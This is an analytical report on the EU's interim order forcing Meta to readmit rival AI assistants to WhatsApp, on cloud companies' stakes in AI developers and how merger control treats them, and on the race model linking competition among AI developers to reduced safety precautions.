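The Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025 and left out Italy, where the national authority was already at work.

| Date | Step | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Commission opens proceedings | 0 |
| 9 February 2026 | Statement of objections | 67 |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rivals for a fee | 90 |
| 15 April 2026 | Supplementary statement of objections | 132 |
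| 9 June 2026 | Interim measures | 187 |

Meta answered the first statement of objections on 2 March and replaced the ban with a fee two days later. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban. It also extended its investigation to Italy, in cooperation with the Italian authority, so the case now covered the whole EEA, according to the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026).

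The order of 9 June gave Meta five working days to readmit general-purpose assistants on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, which meant free of charge. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The measures last until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first.

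Ordinary investigations take about four years on average, and the Shopping investigation took 79 months. In this case, the Commission needed just over six months. At the growth rate METR currently estimates, the time horizon of AI systems would still more than triple in that time, but it would grow about ten-thousandfold in four years.

The order was less quick for the rivals, who spent almost five months either banned or facing a fee that the Commission thought they could not afford. More than half of the 187 days came after Meta changed its policy, because the Commission had to assess the new terms and give Meta another chance to reply. A company can gain time by revising its conduct mid-case, even if the revision changes little.

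### An infringement at first sight

Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, which sets the procedure for cases under Articles 101 and 102, allows the Commission to order interim measures if it finds an infringement "at first sight" and action is urgent because of the risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The Commission must show that an infringement is likely, but it does not have to prove it as fully as in a final decision.

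According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta has probably dominated the EEA market for consumer communication apps since at least January 2023. Steptoe attributes this to WhatsApp's many users and its network effects. A messaging app is useful only if people's friends are on it, so few people switch alone.

The suspected abuse is a refusal of access. Under the *Bronner* judgment, which Google invoked unsuccessfully in the Shopping case, a rival normally has to show that it cannot do without the access. The Commission had an easier case to make because Meta had withdrawn access it had previously granted. The Court of Justice had also relaxed the *Bronner* test in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for car dashboards. It held that a company that has built a digital platform for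 others to use can commit an abuse by refusing a rival access, even if the rival could survive without the platform. The Commission's description of the WhatsApp interface as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties" closely follows that judgment.

Steptoe nevertheless expects the main case to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive. The Commission may then have to prove more than the Android Auto judgment requires. Indispensability would also be hard to prove for OpenAI, which gained most of its users through its own app and website.

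A company may normally charge for its services, so the case against the fee needed a further argument. In Ribera (2026), *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Teresa Ribera, the competition chief, said the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors", but gave no figures. Such a fee could work as a ban. If Meta charged five cents for every reply, for example, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the assistant's maker €30 a month. Many people use assistants for free, and a typical subscription costs less than that. Meta AI would not have the same problem, because any fee it paid would stay within Meta.

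The Commission restored the old terms, so it did not have to calculate a fair price. In the App Store case, Apple, like Meta, replaced a ban with a charge, and the dispute over the size of that charge continued after the investigation ended. A regulator can restore old terms only if the platform was open before. If WhatsApp had never admitted assistants, the Commission would have had to design the terms of access itself, which is much harder to do in six months.

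### The risk of waiting

The second condition concerns damage to competition, so a complainant's lost revenue is not enough. The Commission argued that small companies and newcomers could still challenge large ones in the market for assistants. Assistants that lose an important route to users also lose data and revenue they could use to improve. Ribera warned that the market might have "tipped" by the end of the investigation, meaning that one company's lead would be too large for others to overcome.

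The argument is convincing for small providers. An assistant that people use mainly inside messaging apps may not survive several years without access to the largest one, and a later judgment in its favour would not revive it. The argument is weaker for the market as a whole, since ChatGPT and Gemini had large audiences outside WhatsApp and Meta was very unlikely to drive them out. Ribera also mentioned that Europe has about 6,700 AI start-ups, but most of them presumably do not make general-purpose assistants, so the figure is a poor guide to how many companies the order protects.

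The Commission must also consider whether an order would burden the company disproportionately. Ribera answered that Meta only had to return to its earlier practice and did not need to build anything. If the final decision goes in Meta's favour, Meta will have lost up to three years of fees from rival assistants, but a company of its size can bear that loss more easily than a start-up can bear three years without customers.

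### Meta's objections and its appeal

Meta denied that its interface was a key distribution channel for chatbots, since people can reach them in other ways. It also argued that the chatbots strained its systems, and later that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in the full text of its decision, published on 20 October 2026, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

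Strain on Meta's systems is a plausible concern, because a conversation with an assistant can produce far more messages than a question about a flight. But Meta's offer in March to admit rivals that paid weakens this as a reason to exclude them, since its systems could evidently carry the traffic. A volume limit for every business would have addressed the strain more directly.

Meta said the order allowed "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" to use a paid service for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection has some force, since OpenAI could afford a reasonable fee. But WhatsApp charges businesses mainly for messages they initiate, such as advertising. A reply to a customer who writes first is a "service message", which was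 free before the change, and almost everything an assistant sends is a reply. The order therefore gives assistants roughly the same treatment as other businesses, although assistants use WhatsApp much more heavily.

Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The appeal does not by itself suspend the order. Steptoe noted soon after the June deadline that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access. The Commission does not appear to have fined Meta for disobeying the order. The main investigation continues, and Ribera hopes to finish it before the measures expire.

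### Why the Commission had used the power only once

In 1980, in the *Camera Care* case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures, although no regulation then mentioned them. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, a supplier of sales data to drug companies, to license the map of sales areas on which its German data were based. An EU court suspended the order within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the order. According to Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026), this experience is probably one reason the Commission chose not to use the power for almost two decades.

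In October 2019, the European Commission imposed interim measures on Broadcom, an American company that makes chips for television boxes and modems. Broadcom's contracts led six large customers to buy exclusively or almost exclusively from it, and the Commission ordered it to stop applying those terms. The Commission feared that rivals would gradually lose ground and reasoned that irreparable harm need not be sudden, a view the Meta decision builds on. Broadcom offered commitments, which ended the case in 2020 before any court had ruled on the order.

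Vestager, then competition commissioner, said that she did not expect to wait another 18 years before using the measures again, and the Commission next used them almost seven years later. It rarely uses the power partly because the legal test is demanding and the procedure has nearly as many steps as a full case. Kirkwood also cites the researcher Carla Farinhas, who argues that the growing emphasis on proving economic effects made the Commission reluctant to intervene early.

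Meta's appeal will probably lead to the first judgment on interim measures under the 2003 rules. Meta can cite IMS Health, but its position is weaker in one respect because Meta had already given competitors access to WhatsApp, whereas IMS Health had to share something it had refused to license to them.

### Plans for a faster procedure

In July 2025 the European Commission asked for views on revising Regulation 1/2003. Its *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025) acknowledges that the present procedure rules out interim measures in cases of "extreme" urgency. It proposes an easier legal test, fewer procedural steps, or both. Companies under investigation might also get a deadline for offering commitments.

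Experience in the member states suggests that procedure matters more than the legal test for interim measures. Fifteen national authorities apply the same test as the Commission and 12 apply a less demanding one, according to Gürer, Duval and Dibbits, lawyers at Linklaters. In Austria, for example, it is enough to show that an infringement is likely. But Italy's test is almost the same as the EU's, and the Italian authority still issued its order five and a half months before the Commission. The Commission's evaluation, as summarised by IEU Monitoring, found that the authorities that use interim measures most often have lighter procedures, and only some of them also have an easier test.

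The consultation drew 82 responses, many of which supported changing both the test and the procedure, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025). Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) reports that companies were much more critical of orders without a prior hearing. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, opposes lower thresholds because the Commission would then more often stop conduct that later turned out to be lawful. This objection is serious where an order forces a company to redesign a product, but it has less weight where the company only has to go back to what it was doing a few months earlier.

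Norton Rose Fulbright expects the Commission to keep the test largely unchanged but shorten the procedure, for example by replacing the hearing with written arguments in urgent cases. A shorter procedure would have saved some weeks in the Meta case, but it would not have prevented the delay that followed Meta's new policy, unless the Commission could word its first objections to cover any later terms with the same effect. The Commission planned to propose the reform in the third quarter of 2026 and expected the member states to adopt it in 2027 or 2028.

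### Open access without safety conditions

The order protects companies that want to enter the market and users who want a choice of assistants, but it sets no safety conditions for those assistants. The Commission could hardly have added any on its own initiative, because Article 8 concerns damage to competition. None of the arguments MLex reports from Meta's defence concerns safety.

Meta's general rules for business accounts still apply, so it can presumably remove an account that sends spam or defrauds people. But requiring assistants to pass a safety test would depart from the terms of October 2025, and Meta would risk a fine if it did so without the Commission's consent. So no one has to check an assistant before it reaches WhatsApp's users, whereas Google may restrict the most sensitive Android functions to assistants that meet a security standard.

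The danger is smaller on WhatsApp, because an assistant there sees only the messages people send it and cannot operate their phones. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack could ask the same assistant on its website. The order mainly gives assistants a larger audience, which matters most for dangers that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice or manipulation. It probably does little to encourage new companies to train frontier models, since small assistants usually run on other companies' models.

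Users with a choice of assistants may leave one that gives poor answers, but they cannot tell how carefully its developer tested it for dangerous abilities. If the Commission finds an abuse in the main case, its final decision could let Meta set a safety standard for assistants on WhatsApp, provided that Meta AI also had to meet it and someone other than Meta did the testing.

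## Cloud companies' investments in AI developers

The WhatsApp order helps AI developers reach users, but frontier developers also need computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of theirs from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which own shares in the developers they supply and also compete with them. Authorities in Europe and the United States examined these partnerships between 2023 and 2025 and blocked none of them, mostly because the investors had too little influence, or the developers too little revenue, for merger control to apply.

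### How the deals work

A cloud company invests in a developer, and the developer promises to spend a minimum sum renting the cloud company's computers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that agrees to rent $5 billion of computing power a year for eight years. The developer can train larger models than it could otherwise afford. After two years, the cloud company has received $10 billion in rent and still owns its shares, although it has to build and power the data centres.

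The developer usually owes the minimum payment even if it does not need the computers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Anthropic must pay both companies "regardless of actual usage". The investor can also provide its money in stages. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts.

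In a more unusual arrangement, the chip designer Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in Anthropic notes, a form of debt, in place of quarterly rent for equipment. Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt, and Anthropic cannot draw any of the money in cash.

Other terms affect how much influence the investor gains. An exclusivity clause can oblige the developer to rent computing power from one provider or sell its models only through that provider's cloud. A revenue share gives the investor a percentage of the developer's sales, and a licence lets it use the models in its own products. The investor may also get a board seat, which carries a vote, or an observer seat, which only lets it attend meetings. Microsoft took an observer seat at OpenAI after the board crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

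### The terms in late 2026

Microsoft's rights over OpenAI have shrunk. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider and the only outside company with broad rights to its technology. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, although they normally appear first on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue (20%, according to the Vietnamese site index.vn) until 2030, up to a fixed total. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Under earlier terms, some of Microsoft's rights would have ended once OpenAI reached human-level AI.

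The change followed a dispute over Amazon, which had committed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft considered suing both companies because it thought their cloud agreement infringed its exclusive rights, according to press reports summarised by Quartz (2026). Even without exclusivity, Microsoft earned $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

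Anthropic spreads its business over more suppliers. Its model Claude is available on the three largest clouds, and Amazon remains its main cloud provider and training partner, according to a company announcement reposted by the Singaporean investor GIC. Amazon's $18 billion investment consists of $8 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $10 billion in non-voting preferred stock. Another $15 billion was still available in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

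| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested | More than $13 billion | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Stake | 27% at the 2025 restructuring | 14.6%, non-voting | 13.4%, non-voting |
| Cloud spending | Additional $250 billion planned | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Source | Quartz, 24matins | Lichtenberg | Lichtenberg |

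Amazon's stake in Anthropic could grow to 23.6% if all its notes converted to shares. The notes can convert only while Amazon holds 12% or less, a cap that Amazon chose not to waive when Anthropic went public. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, which owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

Cloud companies also distribute the models. Their marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The cloud companies keep a fee and can see some of Anthropic's prices. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might also put their own computing needs first, and called the conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

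### How much influence counts as a merger

Merger control applies to a minority investment only if it gives the investor enough power over the other company, and how much power is enough differs between countries. Most authorities can also review an investment only if the target does a certain amount of local business.

The Commission asks whether the investor has gained control, meaning the lasting ability to exercise decisive influence. The power to veto the budget or the choice of senior managers is normally enough. A large shareholding alone may not be enough. Supply contracts can contribute to control if they make a company very dependent on one partner.

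British law recognises three levels of influence over a company. The lowest is material influence over its policy, which an investor can have through a modest stake or close commercial ties. The second is de facto control, where the investor decides policy in practice without owning a majority, and the highest is a majority of the votes. A move from one level to the next counts as a new merger, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) normally has four months to investigate once the deal is complete and public. Germany also has a low threshold, "competitively significant influence", but if a deal qualifies only because of its price, the target must have substantial business in Germany.

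| Decision | Deal | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, November 2023 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Enough influence, but too little German business when Microsoft acquired it |
| UK, May 2024 | Microsoft and Mistral | No material influence |
| European Commission, June 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | No lasting control |
| UK, September 2024 | Amazon and Anthropic | Anthropic too small in the UK |
| UK, November 2024 | Google and Anthropic | No material influence |
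| UK, March 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Material influence, but no move to de facto control |

Germany's decision shows how the timing of an investment can prevent a review. Its competition authority thought that Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI with its first investment in 2019, when OpenAI had hardly any business in Germany. ChatGPT's release three years later made OpenAI important there, but did not make the 2019 deal reviewable. The authority reserved the right to look again if Microsoft's influence increased.

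The British decision on Microsoft followed similar reasoning. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but it was much too late to review that step, so the CMA considered only whether Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control. OpenAI's dependence on Azure suggested that it might have, but in January 2025 the two companies loosened their cloud arrangement. Two months later, the CMA decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI and that the CMA therefore had no power to investigate. Reaching that decision took 15 months. At the growth rate METR currently estimates, the time horizon of AI systems would grow about eighteenfold in that time.

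Some critics suspected that political pressure had influenced the CMA's decision. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, had replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The decision is not surprising, though, because the Commission had already found, under its own test, that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. In June 2024 Vestager, then competition commissioner, said that the Commission would instead examine the exclusivity clauses under the ordinary antitrust rules. No formal case against Microsoft and OpenAI followed.

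The CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic harmed competition. It rejected the Amazon case only because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined share of any relevant UK market was below 25%. In the Google case, it found that Google's shareholding and its role as supplier and distributor did not give it material influence over Anthropic.

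The developer's size would probably no longer prevent a review. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and since January 2025 the CMA has had an additional test aimed at purchases by large companies. A new review would depend on whether an investor's influence had increased. Anthropic owes Google far more than it did in 2024 and sells much of its output through cloud companies, but it has three large suppliers and its cloud investors still have no votes. The Commission would probably reach the same conclusion as before, but the CMA might not, because its test requires less influence.

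In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, so the government does not have to prove control. But companies generally have to notify the antitrust agencies in advance only when they buy voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock, which reduces their influence and means the agencies may learn of an investment only after it has happened.

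In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to supply their contracts for a study. Its staff report of January 2025 described the investors' rights to revenue, consultation and information, and the developers' commitments to spend on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder to change provider, and give cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals. They did not apply a merger test or accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two Republican commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chair three days later, objected that parts of the report speculated about future harm.

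These investments create conflicts of interest, but their size is hard to judge. Suppose a customer worth $100 a year in profit leaves Google's Gemini for Claude, and Anthropic earns the same $100. Google recovers about $13 of its loss through its 13.4% stake in Anthropic, and it may earn more from Anthropic's rent and marketplace fees. It still has a strong reason to compete for the customer, though slightly less than if it had no stake. Lina Khan, who started the FTC study as chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

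### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

In March 2024 Microsoft absorbed the start-up Inflection without buying any shares, so the deal did not have the form of a takeover. It hired two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff of about 70, and reportedly paid some $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection continued to exist but stopped competing seriously at the frontier. Amazon reached a similar agreement with Adept that June, and Google with Character.AI in August. In December 2025 Nvidia used the same method with the chip company Groq, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion.

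The CMA decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of its technology counted as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and was not a strong competitor. This is a reasonable assessment of competition between chatbots, but it is less useful for judging the loss of a team that could train large models. Two months later, Germany's authority also called the arrangement a merger, but it could not review the deal because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

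The Commission was also prepared to treat it as a merger, but a judgment about a different industry prevented this. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, had bought Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no European sales. The deal fell below the merger thresholds of the EU and every member state, but from 2021 the Commission had encouraged national authorities to refer such deals to it under Article 22 of the EU's merger rules. The Commission prohibited the takeover in 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million for completing it during the review.

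On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot refer a deal to the Commission if it has no power to review the deal itself. The Commission therefore lost jurisdiction over Illumina and had to withdraw its decisions in that case. Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine the Inflection deal, but they withdrew their requests after the judgment. The Commission closed the matter that month.

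The EU has not lowered its thresholds since, but several member states, including Denmark, Ireland and Italy, have given their authorities the power to call in deals below the national thresholds. *Illumina* allows these authorities to refer such deals to the European Commission, as Italy did with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. If Nvidia wins its challenge to that referral, this route will also narrow. The Court of Justice held in *Towercast* in 2023 that authorities can also examine a dominant company's unreviewed takeover as an abuse of dominance. This remedy is slow, which is a problem for hiring deals because nobody can order engineers to return to a start-up they have left.

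### The suit over Microsoft's supply of computing power

Customers have also tried to challenge the partnerships. In October 2025 eleven ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California on behalf of all paying users. Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) argues that OpenAI had to obtain its computing power from Azure, so Microsoft could limit the output of a company that competed with its own assistant, Copilot. The subscribers claim that Microsoft did so, and that this raised prices and made ChatGPT slower and less capable.

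The subscribers' main evidence comes from June 2025, when Microsoft allowed OpenAI to buy computing power from Google. According to the complaint, the price OpenAI charged developers for its models immediately fell by 80%, and new features followed. The subscribers call this a natural experiment. The timing is suggestive, but developers' prices were already falling fast, partly because of competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and more efficient software could also have lowered OpenAI's costs. The evidence that subscribers were harmed is weaker still. The plaintiffs paid about $20 a month in both 2023 and 2025, so their loss must consist mainly of lower quality, which is harder to measure than a price.

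A federal judge refused Microsoft's request to send ChatGPT subscribers' lawsuit to private arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The subscribers also wanted an order barring future restrictions, but the April 2026 agreement has removed much of the need for one. A Section 1 claim may still be a better way to challenge exclusivity than merger control, because it concerns a contract's effect and does not require proof that Microsoft controls OpenAI.

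### Mergers involving frontier developers

No two leading frontier developers have merged. OpenAI's board reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger during the crisis of November 2023, but Anthropic declined. Authorities would have assessed the merger's effect on competition without first having to decide whether one company had gained control of another, a question that minority stakes raise.

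The largest recent mergers were between Elon Musk's companies. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026. Merger control applies to changes in who controls a company, so it mostly does not cover combinations of businesses that one person already controls. But the second merger did change the market, because SpaceX now rents Anthropic computing power in Colossus 1 and 2, data centres built for xAI, and so has become another supplier that competes with its customer.

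Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would create a similar combination. Nvidia already sells chips to most frontier developers and bought shares in Anthropic when it went public. The purchase would also give it the main website for open models. Each link may look harmless to an authority that reviews it alone. The links' combined effect is easier to see in a market study like the FTC's, but an authority cannot impose conditions through a study.

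### Effects on safety

Cloud companies' investments can pressure AI developers to move quickly. If Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon were spread evenly, they would total about $28 billion a year, which would make it expensive to stop selling AI. A pause in training would be easier to afford, because Anthropic could use the computers to serve customers or test its models. Funding that depends on revenue creates a more direct incentive to release better models sooner, although nobody outside the companies knows how demanding Google's targets are.

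This pressure from investors is easy to exaggerate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public. That would have let it go without further money from Google for a time, but would not have covered all its computing commitments, which he puts at about $800 billion. He also reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. These plans seem to result more from competition than from shareholders' instructions.

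An investor can influence safety decisions without a vote. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors, but it could not do so once Microsoft was ready to hire the staff. Microsoft had this influence without formal control, which is one reason to doubt that a test of control captures the influence that matters most.

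Microsoft had also bypassed a safety procedure before, when it tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the approval of the joint safety board that it and OpenAI had set up to review releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* about this in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. A company that licenses a developer's models can therefore release them itself, and the developer's own caution may not be enough. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is no longer exclusive, so several companies could now be in this position.

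Anthropic has stronger formal protection against control by its cloud investors. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the directors, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will act mainly as a safety body and thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it. Even if he is right, Amazon and Google could not vote for a faster release and would have to use their power over chips and sales to push for one.

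Amazon and Microsoft now each have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In principle, a shared supplier could improve safety by requiring the same tests in its large computing contracts with every laboratory. The terms Microsoft announced in April 2026 include no such requirement, and a supplier with its own models would be tempted to write tests that suited it. A shared investor could also learn one laboratory's plans and use them in dealing with the other, which would give both laboratories a reason to reveal less about their models, including the models' dangers.

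The case for these investments is that they have kept developers other than the cloud companies at the frontier, some of which put more emphasis on safety than their rivals. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and they could hardly have paid for frontier training from early sales. If only companies with their own clouds could afford it, Google and Microsoft would have more power over how carefully AI is developed. But a safety-minded laboratory at the frontier also adds to the competition that speeds up development, so the benefit depends on whether its influence on other developers and on regulation outweighs the additional speed.

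Money from cloud companies was harder to replace in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from its public offering, and Amazon and Google could sell their shares to other investors on the stock market. Forcing Google to sell its AI stakes, which the American government proposed and then dropped, would therefore do Anthropic less damage today than in 2025. It would also achieve less, because Google would still supply a large part of Anthropic's computing power. A rule requiring cloud companies to allocate scarce chips fairly and keep customers' information from their own AI teams would address that dependence more directly than a sale of shares.

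## Does rivalry between AI developers make them less careful?

The cloud companies' money has helped keep several developers at the frontier, and American officials welcome the result. *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Casper, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, called competition among the makers of large language models "pretty ferocious" in August 2026 and saw greater antitrust risks in chips and other inputs. The same competition alarms people who worry about accidents. Much of their case goes back to a short mathematical model published nine years before ChatGPT.

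### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

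A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, sets how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, the weakest team can draw level with the strongest by dropping every precaution. If µ is 4, doing so closes only a quarter of the gap between them.

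Suppose two fully hostile teams (e = 1) with µ = 1 don't know their own capability or each other's. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins about 59.5% of the time and avoids disaster in 90% of those wins, so its expected value rises to about 0.535. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5. If one team then cut to 0.4, its expected value would fall from 0.25 to about 0.24, so both stay at 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

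With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A small cut in safety adds as much to a team's chance of winning as before, but the team bears the extra risk only if it wins, which now happens one time in five. In general, the safety level in this case is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but not their rivals', and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster calculated from their formulas.

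| Hostility (e) | Weight of ability (µ) | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | Own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | Own capability | 4.7% | 4.0% |
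| 0.5 | 4 | Everyone's capability | 12% | 27% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster always falls when teams are less hostile to one another or when capability matters more relative to risk-taking. They were surprised to find that the risk is never higher when teams know less about capabilities. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability, because the weaker teams then take the risks and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak. When µ, the weight on capability, is 4, five teams are barely safer than two, but when µ is 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

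Publishing every team's capability also has mixed effects. Compared with keeping capabilities private, it makes the race safer when µ is 1 and hostility is moderate, but much more dangerous when µ is 4. When capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but its safety is limited to its lead divided by e, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

This last case looks most like the present market. Developers publish benchmark scores, and Ryan Baasch, the White House official who counted at least five frontier laboratories, was pleased that they overtake each other every week. In the model, leads are dangerous when they are small and public, and adding teams always increases the danger.

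A realistic value of µ is harder to determine. If a developer spends an extra month on testing, the model it releases will have a time horizon about 18% shorter than the one a rival could offer by then, at the growth rate METR currently estimates. That may be enough to lose first place, which points to a low µ. But a company can't make up for a lack of billions of dollars' worth of computing power by being reckless, so ability and money decide whether most companies can compete at all.

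Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number. A merger authority would normally treat the loss of a strong competitor as the main argument against such a deal.

### Objections to the model

The model assumes that more safety means less speed. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a collection of posts headed *ai arms race*, objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. This is plainly true of everyday reliability, since a company will not pay for an agent that deletes its files. It is less true of rare dangers, because a model that would help one user in a million make a weapon is just as good a product for everyone else. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

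The model also has only one race, with one winner. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) varies the time it takes to win. When someone can win soon, developers who ignore safety do better than those who don't, which harms society, so regulation is justified under certain conditions. When the race is long, there are conditions under which society gains from more risk-taking and rules that enforce caution do harm. A regulator would therefore need to know how soon the race could be won, if it can be won at all, and developers disagree about that.

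In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that competition would reward caution if customers, courts and regulators reliably punished careless companies. They doubt that these pressures are strong enough for AI, because users often cannot judge a system's safety and much of the harm would fall on other people. Developers therefore face a collective action problem, since none wants to slow down alone. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when developers trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, and lose little if another developer defects.

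### Why fewer firms can keep a pact more easily

In the race model, all the teams would gain from a binding promise to be safe. With two hostile teams, each team's expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.25, and with five it would be 0.2 instead of 0.04. Economists have studied whether competitors can keep such promises without a court to enforce them, but mostly for price cartels.

In the standard version, n equal firms sell the same product and set their prices each period. As long as all of them charge the high price, they share the market's profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm earns a profit from then on. The discount factor δ is the weight a firm puts on next period's profit compared with this period's. If π is the market's profit per period at the high price, keeping to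 that price is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ) to each firm and undercutting is worth π. The high price therefore holds if δ is at least 1 − 1/n.

Suppose the market yields €100 million a year. With two firms, each earns €50 million a year from the pact or €100 million once by cheating, so the pact holds if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. With five firms, each earns only €20 million a year from the pact but could still make €100 million by cheating, so δ must be at least 0.8. With ten firms, δ must be at least 0.9.

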